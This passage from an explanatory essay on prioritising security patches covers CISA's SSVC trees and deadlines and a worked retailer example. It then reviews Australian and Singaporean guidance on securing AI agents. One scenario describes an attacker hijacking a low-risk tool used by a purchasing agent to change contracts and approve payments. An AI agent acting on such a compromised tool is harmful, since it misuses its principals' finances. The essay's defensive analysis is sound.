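| None known | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
| None known | Yes | Either | Track | Track | Attend |
| Published method | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* |
| Published method | No | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
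| Published method | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Published method | Yes | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

"Track" means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching it more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. Mission impact counts heavily, so an organisation may fix an unexploited flaw in an essential system before a flaw that attackers are using in a non-essential one.

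Suppose somebody has published a way to exploit the flaw in the retailer's file parser, attackers can automate it, and it gives them total control of the parser. Reading attachments isn't essential to the shop, so an analyst would answer the mission question with low or at most medium, and under this tree the patch could wait for the usual schedule. The sealed compartment doesn't affect that result, because CISA tells analysts not to count such protections when they judge how much the mission depends on a component. A program in the order system with the same kind of flaw would get an "Attend" even if it were equally well sealed.

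### Deadlines without the mission question

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a binding directive on patching for US federal agencies. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the deadlines, which depend on four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control.

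| Known exploited? | Answers to the other three | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | At least two are yes | 3 days, plus a search for signs of a break-in if attackers gain total control |
| Yes | At most one is yes | 14 days |
| No | All three are yes | 3 days |
| No | Exposed, and one of the others is yes | 14 days |
| No | Only exposed, or automatable but not exposed | 60 days |
| No | Neither exposed nor automatable | Next major upgrade |

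The mission question was dropped, probably to make the scheme fast enough for a whole government to use. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes three of the four answers for every flaw, so an agency has to work out only whether its own system is exposed. But two equally exposed systems with the same flaw get the same deadline, even if one holds a lunch menu and the other pays pensions.

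The directive handles the file parser badly. Strangers can send the parser files through the public ticket form, so an analyst could reasonably call it exposed. That gives it a three-day deadline, assuming the same answers on automation and control as before, even though the flaw opens no path to any of the retailer's three outcomes. If the analyst instead decides the parser isn't exposed because it has no network connection, the deadline is 60 days.

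The retailer doesn't have to follow the directive, but CISA recommends the approach to any organisation. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. Even the shortest list may be too long for many teams. Tenable, a security vendor, cites a Verizon report finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

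### A combined procedure

A company can use consequence to decide where to build safeguards, and likelihood and severity to order the patching that remains:

1. Build safeguards against the unacceptable outcomes, worst first, without estimating how likely each one is. Leave out an outcome only if nobody can describe a path to it.
2. For losses the company could absorb, multiply frequency by size and choose the safeguards that save the most per dollar.
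3. Separate the flaws that open a path to an unacceptable outcome from those that don't, and patch the first group first. Include flaws in the safeguards themselves.
4. Within each group, start with flaws that attackers are known to be using, then follow EPSS. Use severity scores to break ties.

Suppose the retailer has built its read-only login and separate backups, and its engineers now have four flaws to patch. The scores here are invented.

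| Flaw in | CVSS | EPSS | Known exploited? | Path to an unacceptable outcome? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop website | 8.2 | 60% | Yes | Yes, to customer records | 1 |
| Backup server's login check | 8.7 | 1% | No | Yes, to the backups | 2 |
| File parser | 9.3 | 4% | No | No | 3 |
| Office printer | 9.4 | 0.2% | No | No | 4 |

CVSS alone would rank the printer first and the website last. EPSS alone would rank the website correctly but put the parser ahead of the backup server, whose login check is one of the barriers the retailer's plan depends on. Replacing CVSS with AIVSS wouldn't help, because three of the four flaws aren't in an agent.

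The column about paths is the weakest part of the procedure because the map behind it may be wrong. For example, the printer might share a network with the accounts department without the map showing it. CISA describes how attackers chain flaws, using a minor one that exposes information to get into a network and a serious one to run code once inside. So the retailer should also set a patching deadline that applies regardless of the map, such as 14 days for any known exploited flaw. This requires some extra patching but limits the damage if the map is missing a path.

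The order of EPSS and CVSS in the fourth step is also debatable. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, EPSS did much better than CVSS on flaws from 2025 but slightly worse on those from early 2026. A team that finds CVSS works better on its own systems could reasonably swap them.

### What governments tell organisations to do

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published guidance telling organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The retailer's agent reads personal data and pays out money, so the retailer would have to greatly reduce what the agent can do to comply.

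For the actions that remain, safeguards should match each action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions always need a person's approval beforehand. The agencies also recommend STPA and its security version, and they prioritize resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

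Much of this guidance fits a ranking by consequence. In one of its scenarios, a purchasing agent has access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and then changes contracts and approves payments. Ranking the tools separately would have put this one near the bottom. The guidance doesn't use severity scores.

But it doesn't rank by outcome either. It doesn't start from a list of losses an organisation can't accept, though it recommends STPA, which does. It also doesn't explain how to weigh a severe but unlikely action against a mild and frequent one. It recommends dozens of practices without prioritising them, so a small team could easily spend its first month on logging while the agent still had an administrator login.

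Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) released an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation (CSA, *Securing Agentic AI*, 2026). The addendum advises organisations to assess risks from what an agent can do, for example by mapping its workflow to find where an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. It then offers controls for each stage of development, with worked examples that include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

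This comes close to mapping an agent's reach, but it starts from capabilities and points of attack and works forward. A team working this way can find many ways in and still have to decide which ones matter. The retailer could use CSA's workflow map to draw its paths, then use its own three outcomes to choose which paths to block first.
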